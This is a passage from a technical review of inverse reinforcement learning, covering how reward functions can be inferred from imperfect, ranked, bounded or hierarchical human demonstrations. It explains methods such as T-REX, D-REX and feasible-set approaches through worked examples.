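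The new method also learned much the same reward as the standard one. The correlation between their rewards averaged 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, compared with about 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88 between repeated runs of a single method. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore came from a better model of planning. The accuracy figures can't establish whether the shared reward is right, because nobody knows the participants' true reward function.

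Kim and colleagues checked their inferences against questionnaires. Pedestrians whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for game scores. More impulsive drivers changed their depth more when close to the car ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment), although this measure was not very consistent between training runs. These checks are useful, but they test the model of planning rather than the reward.

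### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also get better with practice. Someone new to town may try the far café several times before she learns that she prefers the near one, and an observer who takes those visits as settled choices will misread them. Her reward function stays the same while she learns what it is.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, proves that a simple method works if her reward estimates converge on the truth and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a known β. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and calculates the reward function that would produce those frequencies. Suppose the far café is really 1 point better and β is 1, so she eventually goes there 73% of the time, but she chooses at random for the first 20 mornings. The observer would typically estimate the advantage at 0.78 points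 after 100 mornings and 0.98 after 1,000. The observer doesn't have to know how she learns, because her early experiments make up a shrinking share of the record.

The guarantee is weakest for actions she rarely takes. It disappears if the observer assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. A person who goes to the far café every morning has zero regret whether that café is better or the two are equally good, so the observer cannot tell which is true.

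Under that weaker assumption, an assistant can still perform well without learning much about her. It can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she did last time and 0 to everything else, then act on those rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one situation to choose in, the paper proves that the assistant's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1. This way of assigning rewards is very close to Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation. It guarantees good results where she has already learned what to do, but the resulting reward function can't be used to infer what she would want elsewhere.

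### Accurate predictions from the wrong goal

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how prediction can favour the wrong goal. Someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about the steps towards it may well predict less accurately, so an observer who picks the more accurate model would pick the wrong goal.

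Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that a closer look at how the demonstrator works would reveal her goal, and that the correct model would then make better detailed predictions. But they note that a more realistic model doesn't always predict better in practice. For example, linguists expected sentences to have a tree structure, yet for a long time the best predictors of the next word largely ignored it.

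New circumstances can expose some of these mistakes. If a shortcut to the day-100 goal appears, the model that assumes she enjoys the work wrongly predicts that she will ignore it. A good test of an inferred goal therefore uses situations where the competing explanations predict different behaviour, instead of averaging over ordinary days. But a change of circumstances isn't always enough, as the gridworlds with moved walls showed.

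Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if offered a perfectly effective treatment. He may be in denial about the health effects, or convinced that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior across a wide range of real and imagined situations. Most people would still not want an assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. They reject the theory because of what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not reach the same conclusion even with unlimited data about his behavior in other situations.

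## Can several imperfect demonstrators replace a perfect one?

An observer who watches only one person has to guess which of that person's actions are mistakes. Watching several people, or one person's better and worse attempts, lets the observer compare them. Suppose three drivers park 60, 40 and 20 centimetres from the kerb, and someone ranks them from worst to best in that order. Nobody parked perfectly, but the ranking suggests that closer is better, and a learner that inferred this could stop at 10 centimetres and beat all three. The ranking doesn't show where to stop, though, and a learner that extrapolated too far would hit the kerb.

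### Learning from ranked attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals. For two demonstrations τ₁ and τ₂, the model's probability that τ₂ ranks higher is

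P(τ₁ ≺ τ₂) = exp(r(τ₂)) / [exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))],

where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards of the states in τ. Training makes the given rankings as probable as possible. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, applied to the person who ranks the attempts instead of the person who makes them. T-REX therefore needs no model of the demonstrator's mistakes, but it does need a judge who is usually right. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it makes every ranking a coin toss.

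Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. They ranked the demonstrations by the true game score, which they hid from the reward network. A new program then learned to play by maximising the inferred reward and beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, a longer and more complex game, it scored nothing, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

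The program sometimes scored well even though the reward it had inferred was inaccurate. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, but its inferred reward correlated poorly with the true score. It had found a repeatable way to score points that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

The rankings can contain some errors. T-REX still worked on a simulated hopping robot when about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. Online workers who read a short description of each game's goal and compared pairs of videos got 63 to 88% of the pairs right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. T-REX also did about as well on most of the robot tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked a learning program's attempts from earliest to latest. *TROFI* (2025) uses the same formula, with rankings for only part of its data.

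Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the judge. Their method, D-REX, trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random for a growing share of the time, and ranks its attempts from most to least random. The final program beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in Q\*bert it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. They also proved that the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

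(best possible value) − (demonstrator's value) > e_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error in the inferred reward of any state, and e_Φ is the largest gap between the feature expectations of the learned policy and the best one. The absolute values of the reward weights must add up to at most 1. Poor demonstrators are the easiest to surpass. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of only 0.01 limits the guarantee to demonstrators who fall more than 2 points short of the best.

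D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that adding randomness to the demonstrator's behavior makes the results worse. The second assumption fails for consistent mistakes, such as a woman's habit of going to the far café when she would be happier at the near one. Random steps would sometimes lead her to the near café and improve her morning. D-REX would rank those mornings lower because they were more random, and infer that she prefers the far café.

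### Ranking long games

T-REX and D-REX usually compare short excerpts, which works for a running robot because every excerpt contains the whole skill. In a long game, one excerpt may show an attack and another a retreat, and neither is better in itself. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) adapts D-REX to such tasks and tests it on capture-the-flag between two teams of two simulated boats.

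SPLASH compares whole games, sampled at intervals to save computation. It discards a pair if the noise-based ranking contradicts the score or the result. It also requires the final state of a won game to have a higher reward than any starting state, and the final state of a lost game to have a lower one. Demonstrators choose among options the researchers defined in advance, such as "attack" or "guard", instead of steering the boats.

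Using options made a large difference. Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games by human players and trained one copy on the options the players chose and another on the steering commands from the same games. Against a scripted opponent, the copy trained on options won 99 games out of 100, while the other won 2. This result concerns imitation of good demonstrations, since the human players had won 47 of their 50 games. To test the inferred reward, the researchers trained it on noisy, low-scoring games and checked its predictions on better ones. The inferred reward tracked the true score much more closely than D-REX did.

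However, SPLASH had already used that score, the number of flags captured minus the number lost, to filter its training pairs, so it was given much of the goal rather than inferring it. In three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, the team won one, lost one and drew one, but the boats followed the copied policy, not one trained on the inferred reward. Crowley and colleagues leave that training to future work.

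### Estimating who is skilled

A learner might be able to work out which demonstrators are good without being told. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) assume that everyone shares a true reward with weights θ, but that person i acts on distorted weights θ + bᵢ and chooses with reliability βᵢ. Their method estimates θ and every person's bᵢ and βᵢ together by finding the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

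The true shared reward θ provably gives the best possible fit, but other values fit equally well because behaviour depends only on the sum θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is person i's bias. If everyone overvalues the far café by 1 point, the observer can add that point to the shared reward and remove it from each person's bias without changing any prediction. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, such as that people's biases cancel out on average.

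Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, treat each demonstrator as a mixture of one good policy and one bad policy, in unknown proportions that differ from person to person. Their method learns to identify which demonstrator produced an action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the actions into two groups. It can't determine which group is the good one. This is the sign reversal from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, and an expert resolves it by checking a few labels. The main experiments used five checks, but a single one worked about as well.

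In Pan and colleagues' hardest test, only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the good policy. At first, 43 to 79% of the actions that the method labelled good really were, depending on the task. Further training in the simulator raised this to between 88 and 99.9%. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for the best rival method that used all the data. But every dataset contained some expert behaviour, and all the bad actions came from the same policy. The researchers showed that a learner can find good behaviour hidden among bad, which is easier than working out what good behaviour would be when nobody has shown it.

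### A limit on each person's losses

Another approach needs only an upper limit on how much each person loses through their errors, not a full model of those errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies one perfect demonstrator alongside several imperfect ones with known limits. If the perfect demonstrator always goes to the far café, while a friend with the same tastes goes to the near one and loses at most 1 point by doing so, the far café can be at most 1 point better. The perfect demonstrator's choices alone set no such limit. The friend adds no information if she behaves exactly like the perfect demonstrator, or if the limit on her loss is so high that no policy could exceed it.

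Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the perfect demonstrator. (They are not the group that studied varying foresight.) They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d, the share of discounted time it spends on each pair of state and action, so that its normalised value is r · d. The loss of a policy under a candidate reward r is

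SubOpt(r, d) = max r · d′ − r · d,

where the maximum is over every occupancy measure d′ that some policy could produce. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ, and the feasible reward set is

R(D) = { r : SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }.

For any one alternative d′, the condition r · d′ − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ is linear in r. Each demonstrator therefore adds linear constraints that rule out some reward functions, and linear programming can search the rest. The definition does not include a model of how people make mistakes.

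For example, Maya and Tom both get 2 points more from the near café than from the far one, and 2 points more from coffee than from cake. Maya always goes to the near café but tosses a coin to choose between coffee and cake. Tom always orders coffee but tosses a coin to choose the café. Each loses 1 point on average. The observer doesn't know their tastes, but knows that neither loses more than 1 point on average and that the two choices together are worth 4 points. Negative numbers in the table mean that the far café or the cake is better.

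| Near café's advantage | Coffee's advantage | Maya's loss | Tom's loss | Within both bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 | No |
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 | No |

Maya's bound alone shows that the near café is at least 2 points better, but not how the drinks compare. Tom's shows that coffee is at least 2 points better, but not how the cafés compare. Together, the two bounds rule out every reward function except the true one, and an assistant that follows it gets one point more per trip than either Maya or Tom.

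Kim and colleagues fix the scale less strictly, requiring only that rewards be non-negative and sum to 1. This still allows a constant reward, under which nobody loses anything, so they choose the reward in the set that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline policy known to be bad. If the baseline tosses a coin at both choices, this rule picks the true reward for Maya and Tom even if the observer doesn't know the 4-point total. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* instead suggests planning with the average of a bounded part of the feasible set, which needs no baseline.

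### How much the set can shrink

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator with occupancy d′ and bound ε′ makes it strictly smaller exactly when

ε′ < max SubOpt(r, d′) over all r still in the set.

For a newcomer to help, at least one remaining reward must make her look worse than her bound allows. Tom helps because one reward consistent with Maya's behaviour favours cake by 2 points, and under that reward he would lose 3. A simpler condition, ε′ < α / |Z|, is sufficient but not necessary. Here |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the newcomer spends outside them.

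To measure how close the set comes to the right answer, they define a gap, which is the most that the truly best policy, d\*, would lose under any reward left in the set. One guarantee is

Gap ≤ min { ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε },

where the minimum is over all weighted mixtures of the demonstrators, with d and ε averaged using the same weights. The gap is small if some mixture behaves almost perfectly and has a small average bound.

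The other guarantee needs no near-perfect behaviour. Take any wrong reward r̃, under which the best policy would lose more than δ. Suppose that for each one there is a demonstrator k, and a reward r′ under which d\* really is best, such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d\* − dₖ) > 0 and εₖ − δ ≤ SubOpt(r′, dₖ) ≤ εₖ.

Then the gap is at most δ. By the second condition, the demonstrator's bound is nearly exact under r′. By the first, moving from r′ to the wrong reward increases her shortfall relative to d\*, which pushes her past the bound and rules out the wrong reward. Each wrong reward only has to conflict with at least one demonstrator's behaviour, so Maya and Tom can be jointly informative even though each is bad at something. Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

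### When most people are wrong

Counting choices would also have worked for Maya and Tom, who together choose the near café and coffee three times out of four. Counting fails when most people are bad at the same thing. Kim and colleagues prove that in that case the error of maximum entropy and ranking methods can stay constant, even on data for which the paper's first guarantee is arbitrarily tight.

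Their example for maximum entropy has two actions. One demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, while many others always take the worse one. The declared bound for these others is 1, the largest possible loss, so it excludes nothing and the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator. The maximum entropy method treats every choice as some evidence of preference, and with enough bad demonstrators it ranks the worse action first. But this version fixes each person's reliability in advance, always above zero, so the proof doesn't cover methods that estimate reliability from the data, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's.

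The example for ranking methods has a best, a mediocre and a worst action. The data rank one good demonstrator and two mediocre ones above a bad one, but don't compare the good demonstrator with the mediocre ones. The method gives all the reward to the mediocre action. Adding the two missing comparisons would put the best action first, so the example shows the harm of incomplete rankings more than a flaw in the formula.

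The experiments compare the feasible-set method with maximum entropy. A 20-by-20 gridworld had 20 portals that could move an agent between squares, and the best policy used them correctly. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal and ignored the rest. The table gives the loss of the best policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

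| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most important because in them 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal and nobody comes close to the best policy. A low loss doesn't by itself show that a reward is informative, since a constant reward would score a perfect 0.

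A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoids that problem. The model had to answer arithmetic questions by calling a sequence of tools, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues measured how often the trained model scored the correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool. A constant reward would get 50% on this measure. The feasible-set method rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than a constant reward, because it had fitted the demonstrators' mistakes.

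### What if the bounds are wrong?

All this assumes that no bound is too low for the true reward. In practice, someone has to estimate the bounds, and the café example shows the effects of different errors.

| Maya's bound | Tom's bound | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Only the true one |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Several, all favouring the near café and coffee |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Some favour the far café or cake, by up to 1 point |
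| 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | One: near café better by 3, coffee by 1 |

If the bounds are too high, both guarantees still hold in a weaker form, because raising every bound by some amount c raises the guaranteed gap by at most c. Bounds that are too low can rule out the true reward. If they rule out every reward, as in the fourth row, the observer at least knows that something is wrong.

The last row is more worrying, because one bound is too low, the other is too high, and the result looks like a precise answer. The assistant still recommends the near café and coffee, so the gap is zero and nobody would notice the error. If roadworks then make the trip to the near café 2.5 points worse, the far café becomes better by half a point, but the assistant still believes the near one is better. The gap can't detect this error because it measures only whether the remaining rewards lead to the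 best policy in the original environment, not whether they include the true reward.

When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and lowering them gradually while checking performance on held-out data. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer, but for human values the check requires someone who can already tell when a person is doing well. In their gridworld, they gave every demonstrator a bound of 0.1 regardless of skill, so the good results there did not depend on tailoring the bounds to each demonstrator.

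### A mistake that everyone makes

Suppose Maya and Tom both order cake every time, out of habit, though each would be 2 points happier with coffee. Even if we know, correctly, that Maya loses at most 2 points a trip and Tom at most 3, the feasible set contains rewards that favour coffee by up to 2 points and rewards that favour cake by up to 4. Neither guarantee helps, because no mixture of the two ever orders coffee and no reward that favours cake makes either of them look worse. A rule that picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a coin-tossing baseline will then favour cake by the full 4 points.

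The bounds may also be wrong. A judge with the same habit would see nothing wrong with the cake and say that Maya loses nothing and Tom loses 1 point. Those numbers exclude the true reward and imply that cake is at least 2 points better, yet they are consistent with the data.

A ranking or a bound is therefore a normative assumption stated as an order or a number. It can be much easier to supply than a full theory of human error, since people often know who drives well without being able to say why. But it has to come from someone who can recognize the mistake. In the language-model experiment, all five demonstrators wrote "unknown" for most tools, and the researchers had built the bad baseline entirely from that mistake. A third café visitor who orders coffee would correct the inference about Maya and Tom only if someone judged that she was doing well.

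## What goes wrong when one flat reward is fitted to goals at several levels?

Even a demonstrator who makes no mistakes can mislead an observer, because most of what people do in a day is a means to something else. A record of a woman's morning may show that she found her keys, walked to the station and bought a ticket, but not that she did all three only to get to work. Most of the methods described so far fit such a record with a flat model, which has one reward function and single-step choices but no subgoals, options or coarse concepts.

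### Three meanings of "level"

Researchers use the word "level" for at least three different things.

Levels of time concern how long a piece of behaviour lasts. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, give the example of making coffee. One part of that task is adding sugar, which has its own parts, such as picking up a spoon, filling it and tipping it over the cup.

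A goal's level of detail is how much of the world it specifies. Suppose a room contains 20 objects, each of which could be in any of 10 places, and 3 of those places count as tidy for that object. The room has 10²⁰ possible arrangements, and about 3.5 billion of them are tidy. Someone who wants a tidy room doesn't mind which tidy arrangement she gets.

Goals are at different levels of justification when a person wants one for the sake of another. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Miriam wants a vaccination because she doesn't want to catch flu.

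These often occur together, but they don't have to. Someone out for a walk may follow the river and then cross the park, enjoying both for their own sake, so neither part of the walk is a means to the other. A tidy room is a coarse goal even at a single moment, with no sequence of steps. Someone may want low blood pressure for the sake of her health, although neither is a stage in reaching the other.

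### How people divide up what they do

Botvinick and colleagues explain behavior at several timescales with hierarchical reinforcement learning, a machine learning framework. Its building block is the option, which specifies the situations in which the agent can start it, when it ends, and what policy to follow in between. An option usually ends at a subgoal, such as a doorway. The agent learns the option from a "pseudo-reward" for reaching the subgoal but ignores this pseudo-reward when choosing between options, so it can become good at walking to doorways without favoring options just because they end at one. Options also make planning easier. In one of the paper's illustrations, a route that takes seven choices step by step takes two with options.

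Why would a person pick one subgoal over another? Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals to save mental effort. In their example, someone leaving work for the post office goes by way of the café she visits every morning, because she finds the route from there easier to work out. They score a plan as

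value = −(number of steps) − (time spent planning),

averaged over the plans her way of searching might produce. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 15 units of planning, while the route past the café takes 11 steps and 5 units. The direct route scores −25 and the other −16, so she walks past the café although it is further.

Correa and colleagues tested the idea on 806 people, each of whom learned to find their way around a network of eight places. The experiment used 30 networks, drawn at random from the 11,117 possible ones of that size. After 30 practice trips between places that were not directly connected, the participants considered ten trips and named a place they would visit along the way, then a place they would set as a subgoal. Of the theories that derive subgoals from a principle of good design, the one based on planning effort predicted the answers best. The simple rule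 that people favour places on many of the shortest routes predicted them even better.

The participants' routes, however, revealed little about their subgoals. Where several routes were equally short, the one a person took was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had picked a shortest route at random. The difference is statistically significant but small. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, avoided the problem by having participants write programs that produced action sequences, so the structure of their plans was visible in the program.

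Eye movements also provide evidence about how people plan. Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026), in *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, had 34 people play a virtual-reality game with 33 maps. The players studied each map for 15 seconds, then steered a boat to two goals hidden among three or six possible locations. During the 15 seconds, their gaze moved closer to the starting point and shifted from broad sweeps to longer looks at nearby spots. A planner who searched forward one step at a time would probably look outwards from the start instead. The players' gaze also matched the map's bottlenecks more closely than the goal locations. Bottlenecks were the places where an obstacle would most change the distances to the goals. This is weaker evidence for subgoals, since anyone planning a route has reason to check whether a narrow gap is open.

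People also describe their own actions at different levels. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner call their theory of this action identification. *The Emergence of Action* arranges the descriptions on a ladder, from an action's consequences at the top to its physical details at the bottom. A person does the higher thing by doing the lower one. The ladder combines levels of time with levels of justification, because the lower action can be either a part of the higher one or a means to it. People generally prefer the higher descriptions, but Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) note that the need to perform well can push them towards lower ones. Someone who describes their action as "making breakfast" might describe it as "pressing the left-hand button" once the coffee machine jams. An observer therefore can't assume that the person's own goals stay at one level.

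### Mistaking a means for an end

A flat model's central error is to reward something the person wants only as a means to something else. Suppose a woman stands in a corridor, 3 steps from the door to her office. The key hangs 2 steps away in the opposite direction. She loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for getting through the door. One hypothesis is that she wants nothing else, and the other is that she also likes having the key, which is worth another 5 points.

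| Door | What she does | Total if she wants only to get in | Total if she also wants the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Fetches the key and goes in | 3 | 8 |
| Locked | Fetches the key and stops | −2 | 3 |
| Locked | Stays where she is | 0 | 0 |
| Already open | Goes straight in | 7 | 7 |
| Already open | Fetches the key, then goes in | 3 | 8 |

If the door is always locked and she chooses optimally, she fetches the key and goes in under either hypothesis, so watching her for more mornings doesn't help the observer tell which is true. The hypotheses predict different behavior only when the door is already open. If she wants only to get in, she goes straight through. If she also wants the key, she fetches it first, provided she values having it more than avoiding the 4 extra steps. An assistant that wrongly inferred that she likes keys would waste 4 points of her time whenever the door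 was open.

This ambiguity differs from potential shaping, in which any bonus cancels out, because she keeps the 5 points. They matter as soon as the key is no longer necessary.

Mistakes would help the observer a little. If she chose among the three plans for a locked door by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she would fetch the key and go in about 95% of the time if she wanted only to get in, and 99% if she also wanted the key. But a more careful person who wanted only to get in, with a β of about 1.7, would also fetch the key and go in 99% of the time. To distinguish these last two cases, the observer would have to wait for the rare mornings when she did something else. On those mornings she would usually fetch the key and stop if she wanted it for itself, and usually stay where she was if she didn't.

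Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem in people. Participants steered a truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. Ordinary deliveries can't show whether people value reaching the package for its own sake, because every delivery includes it. So the researchers gave 22 people a choice between two packages that differed in their distance from the truck and in the total length of the trip. Anyone who found reaching a package rewarding should have preferred to reach one sooner. The total distance strongly affected their choices (regression coefficient −7.6), but the distance to the package had no detectable effect (−0.16, p = 0.43). For the average participant, the choices were about four times as probable under a model that gave no reward for reaching the package as under one that did.

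The participants' brains nevertheless responded to the package. While 30 people made deliveries in a scanner, the package sometimes jumped further from the truck but closer to the house, leaving the total distance unchanged. The further away it moved, the stronger the response in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to disappointing rewards. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a response to lost pseudo-reward. If they are right, an observer who measures brain activity could make the same error as one who watches behaviour, because a signal that resembles reward may come from a subgoal that the person doesn't value for itself.

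In the corridor, an observer sees both the means and the end, but a record of a longer plan may not include the end. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, someone does 99 days of dull work for a goal on day 100, and an observer could explain nearly every action by assuming that the person enjoys the work. An observer who sees only one week is even worse off, because only one of the 94 possible seven-day stretches includes day 100, when the goal would be revealed.

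Steinhardt and Evans point out that much of the available data has this form. Internet services hold short records of many people, and an observer can't easily tell whether two people who act differently have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. Longer records of one person have systematic gaps. A website may log a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam she takes or the internship she gets as a result, so she would appear to read the notes for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the goal, such as what she does on the last day. This should help, although the observer needs some idea of the goal to identify those predictions.

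### Goals that are too coarse or too fine

An observer who correctly separates means from ends can still describe the end at the wrong level of detail. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that when people write goals for an AI system by hand, detailed goals are tedious and expensive to write, while abstract ones leave room for behaviour that nobody wanted. Inferring the goal from behaviour avoids writing it, but the observer still has to choose a level of detail.

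Suppose a woman tidies her room by carrying books and toys from the floor to the shelves. A robot could infer that the goal is "nothing on the floor", which fits every demonstration, but it may then throw everything in the bin. If it instead infers that the goal is the exact final arrangement, the goal is too specific. The robot would move a book from one suitable shelf to another, and if a mug broke, it could never finish the job.

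Statistical inference can favour the finer goal. Suppose the woman puts her mug on the left-hand shelf four days in a row, when any of three shelves would count as tidy. If she picked a shelf at random each day, the chance of this would be 1 in 81, whereas it would be certain if she wanted the mug on the left. The four days therefore favour the finer goal by 81 to 1. But if the left-hand shelf is simply the nearest, she would put the mug there whichever goal she had, and the four days would not distinguish between them. The observer therefore needs to know how much effort each shelf would have taken her.

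*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2016) found that people take these costs into account when they judge what someone intends. The experiment was set in an imaginary warehouse, where each job had a destination and one or more lists of items to deliver there, and each delivery followed one list. Workers could also pick up other items on their way if this added no steps. For each of 22 jobs, 29 participants saw eight delivery paths and inferred which items were on the lists.

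Nakahashi and colleagues compared the participants' answers with those of a Bayesian model, which assumes that workers walk efficiently from one intended item to the next and that several deliveries may share a list. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers, compared with 0.495 for a model that treated every item a worker picked up as intended. In one job, every path included item 5, but always along with something else. The workers kept leaving the shortest route to reach item 5, so the participants and the Bayesian model inferred that it was the only item on the list. In another job, no path included a detour, but certain items appeared too regularly to be chance.

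The warehouse was an unusually favourable case because the participants knew there were nine possible items, with at most three on a list, and knew the rule for picking up extras. An observer in someone's home has no such set of candidate goals. Methods for inferring a goal in the demonstrator's own concepts are meant to supply one.

Detours can also show that a goal is too coarse. If the woman makes 20 trips to the shelves when she could have swept everything into a bin, the extra effort is good evidence that she wants to keep her things. But this works only for alternatives she had. If the robot has a shredder and she doesn't, her behaviour contains no evidence that she would object to shredding. The more a machine can do that its demonstrator can't, the more ways it has to satisfy a coarse goal, and she never had the chance to reject those extra ways. In the setting that Amin and colleagues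 study, the person demonstrates what she wanted each time the machine surprises her. That can correct a coarse goal, but only after the machine has acted on it.

### Could one detailed reward represent all the levels?

A single reward function can represent layered goals if each state includes enough information. For goals at different timescales, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues note that any hierarchical policy has a flat equivalent as long as the problem is Markov. To meet that condition, the state may have to include things an observer can't see. If a woman turns left at a corner to go to the café and right to go to the post office, her position alone doesn't determine which way she turns, so the state must also include her current errand.

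A flat reward can also represent a coarse goal, by giving 1 point to each of the 3.5 billion tidy arrangements of the room and 0 to all the others. The rule "every object is in one of its three tidy places" produces the same numbers from a list of only 60 places. A learner that looks for such a rule can infer more from a few examples. Twenty demonstrations may be enough for it to identify most of the tidy places, whereas a learner that has to learn a separate number for each arrangement would learn about at most 20 of the 3.5 billion.

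*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) represents human goals as programs that compute a reward. The researchers asked people to invent single-player games with a score, wrote each game as a program, and then generated new programs of the same kind. When the new programs closely resembled the human examples, human judges couldn't tell their games from the ones people had invented. Such a program still outputs an ordinary numerical reward, but it keeps the goal's structure, which a table of numbers would lose. The study shows that programs can express goals people make up for fun, but finding the program behind someone's everyday behaviour is a separate problem.

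De Font-Reaulx argues that levels of justification are harder to represent. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake, the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it affects, and Impact is the difference that o makes to their expected value. Suppose flu is worth −100 points to Miriam, and vaccination reduces her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 points, even if she gets nothing from it directly. If she became immune, it would be worth nothing. An observer who had given "vaccinated" a fixed reward of 6 points would still send her for the injection.

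The argument is right about a bare list of values, but a Markov decision process also has a transition function. An observer can assign −100 points to catching flu, put the two risks into the transition function, and let the planner calculate the 6 points. The reason for the vaccination is then stored in the transition function instead of the reward. This works only if the states include flu and the transition probabilities match Miriam's beliefs. Suppose she believes that the vaccine removes the risk completely, which makes it worth 10 points to her, and she accepts a sore arm that she rates at −8 points. An observer who uses the true risks would infer that she rates flu at −133 points or worse.

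Knowing why someone wants a thing also lets us infer what she would want in situations she has never faced. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had an opportunity to show it. There is no behaviour towards scorpions to fit a reward to, but anyone who knows that people value their health and that scorpions sting can infer the preference. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for such inferences but doesn't test it on real people.

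A flat reward can also reproduce the side effects of planning in levels, but only by representing them as things the person wants. Botvinick and colleagues opened a shortcut between two of four rooms connected by doorways, and simulated agents that had to cross the rooms. Agents that chose one step at a time used the shortcut in 79% of their final attempts and averaged 9.73 steps. Agents that had already learned options for reaching the doorways never used it and averaged 11.79 steps. Botvinick and colleagues compare this to a 1942 experiment in which people who had practised one way of solving word problems did worse on problems that required another.

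An observer with a flat model can explain the longer route only as random error or as a dislike of the shortcut. Dislike fits better because the agents avoid the shortcut every time, but that dislike would have to be worth about two steps or more. Something similar happens when a person divides a goal into parts. Correa, Callaway and colleagues note in *Compositional subgoal representations* that working on one subgoal at a time can make people miss chances to advance two with a single action. If a woman makes separate trips to the baker and the chemist next door, a flat model may conclude that she enjoys the second walk. An assistant that accepted this conclusion would not suggest combining the trips, although she might welcome the suggestion.

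## Can subgoals and skills be inferred along with the reward?

An observer whose model leaves out skills and subgoals will tend to conclude that a person who takes a longer route enjoys it. She may instead be following a route she knows, or stopping somewhere she needs to go. To distinguish these explanations, the observer has to infer her skills and subgoals along with her reward function from the same behaviour.

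### What five detours show

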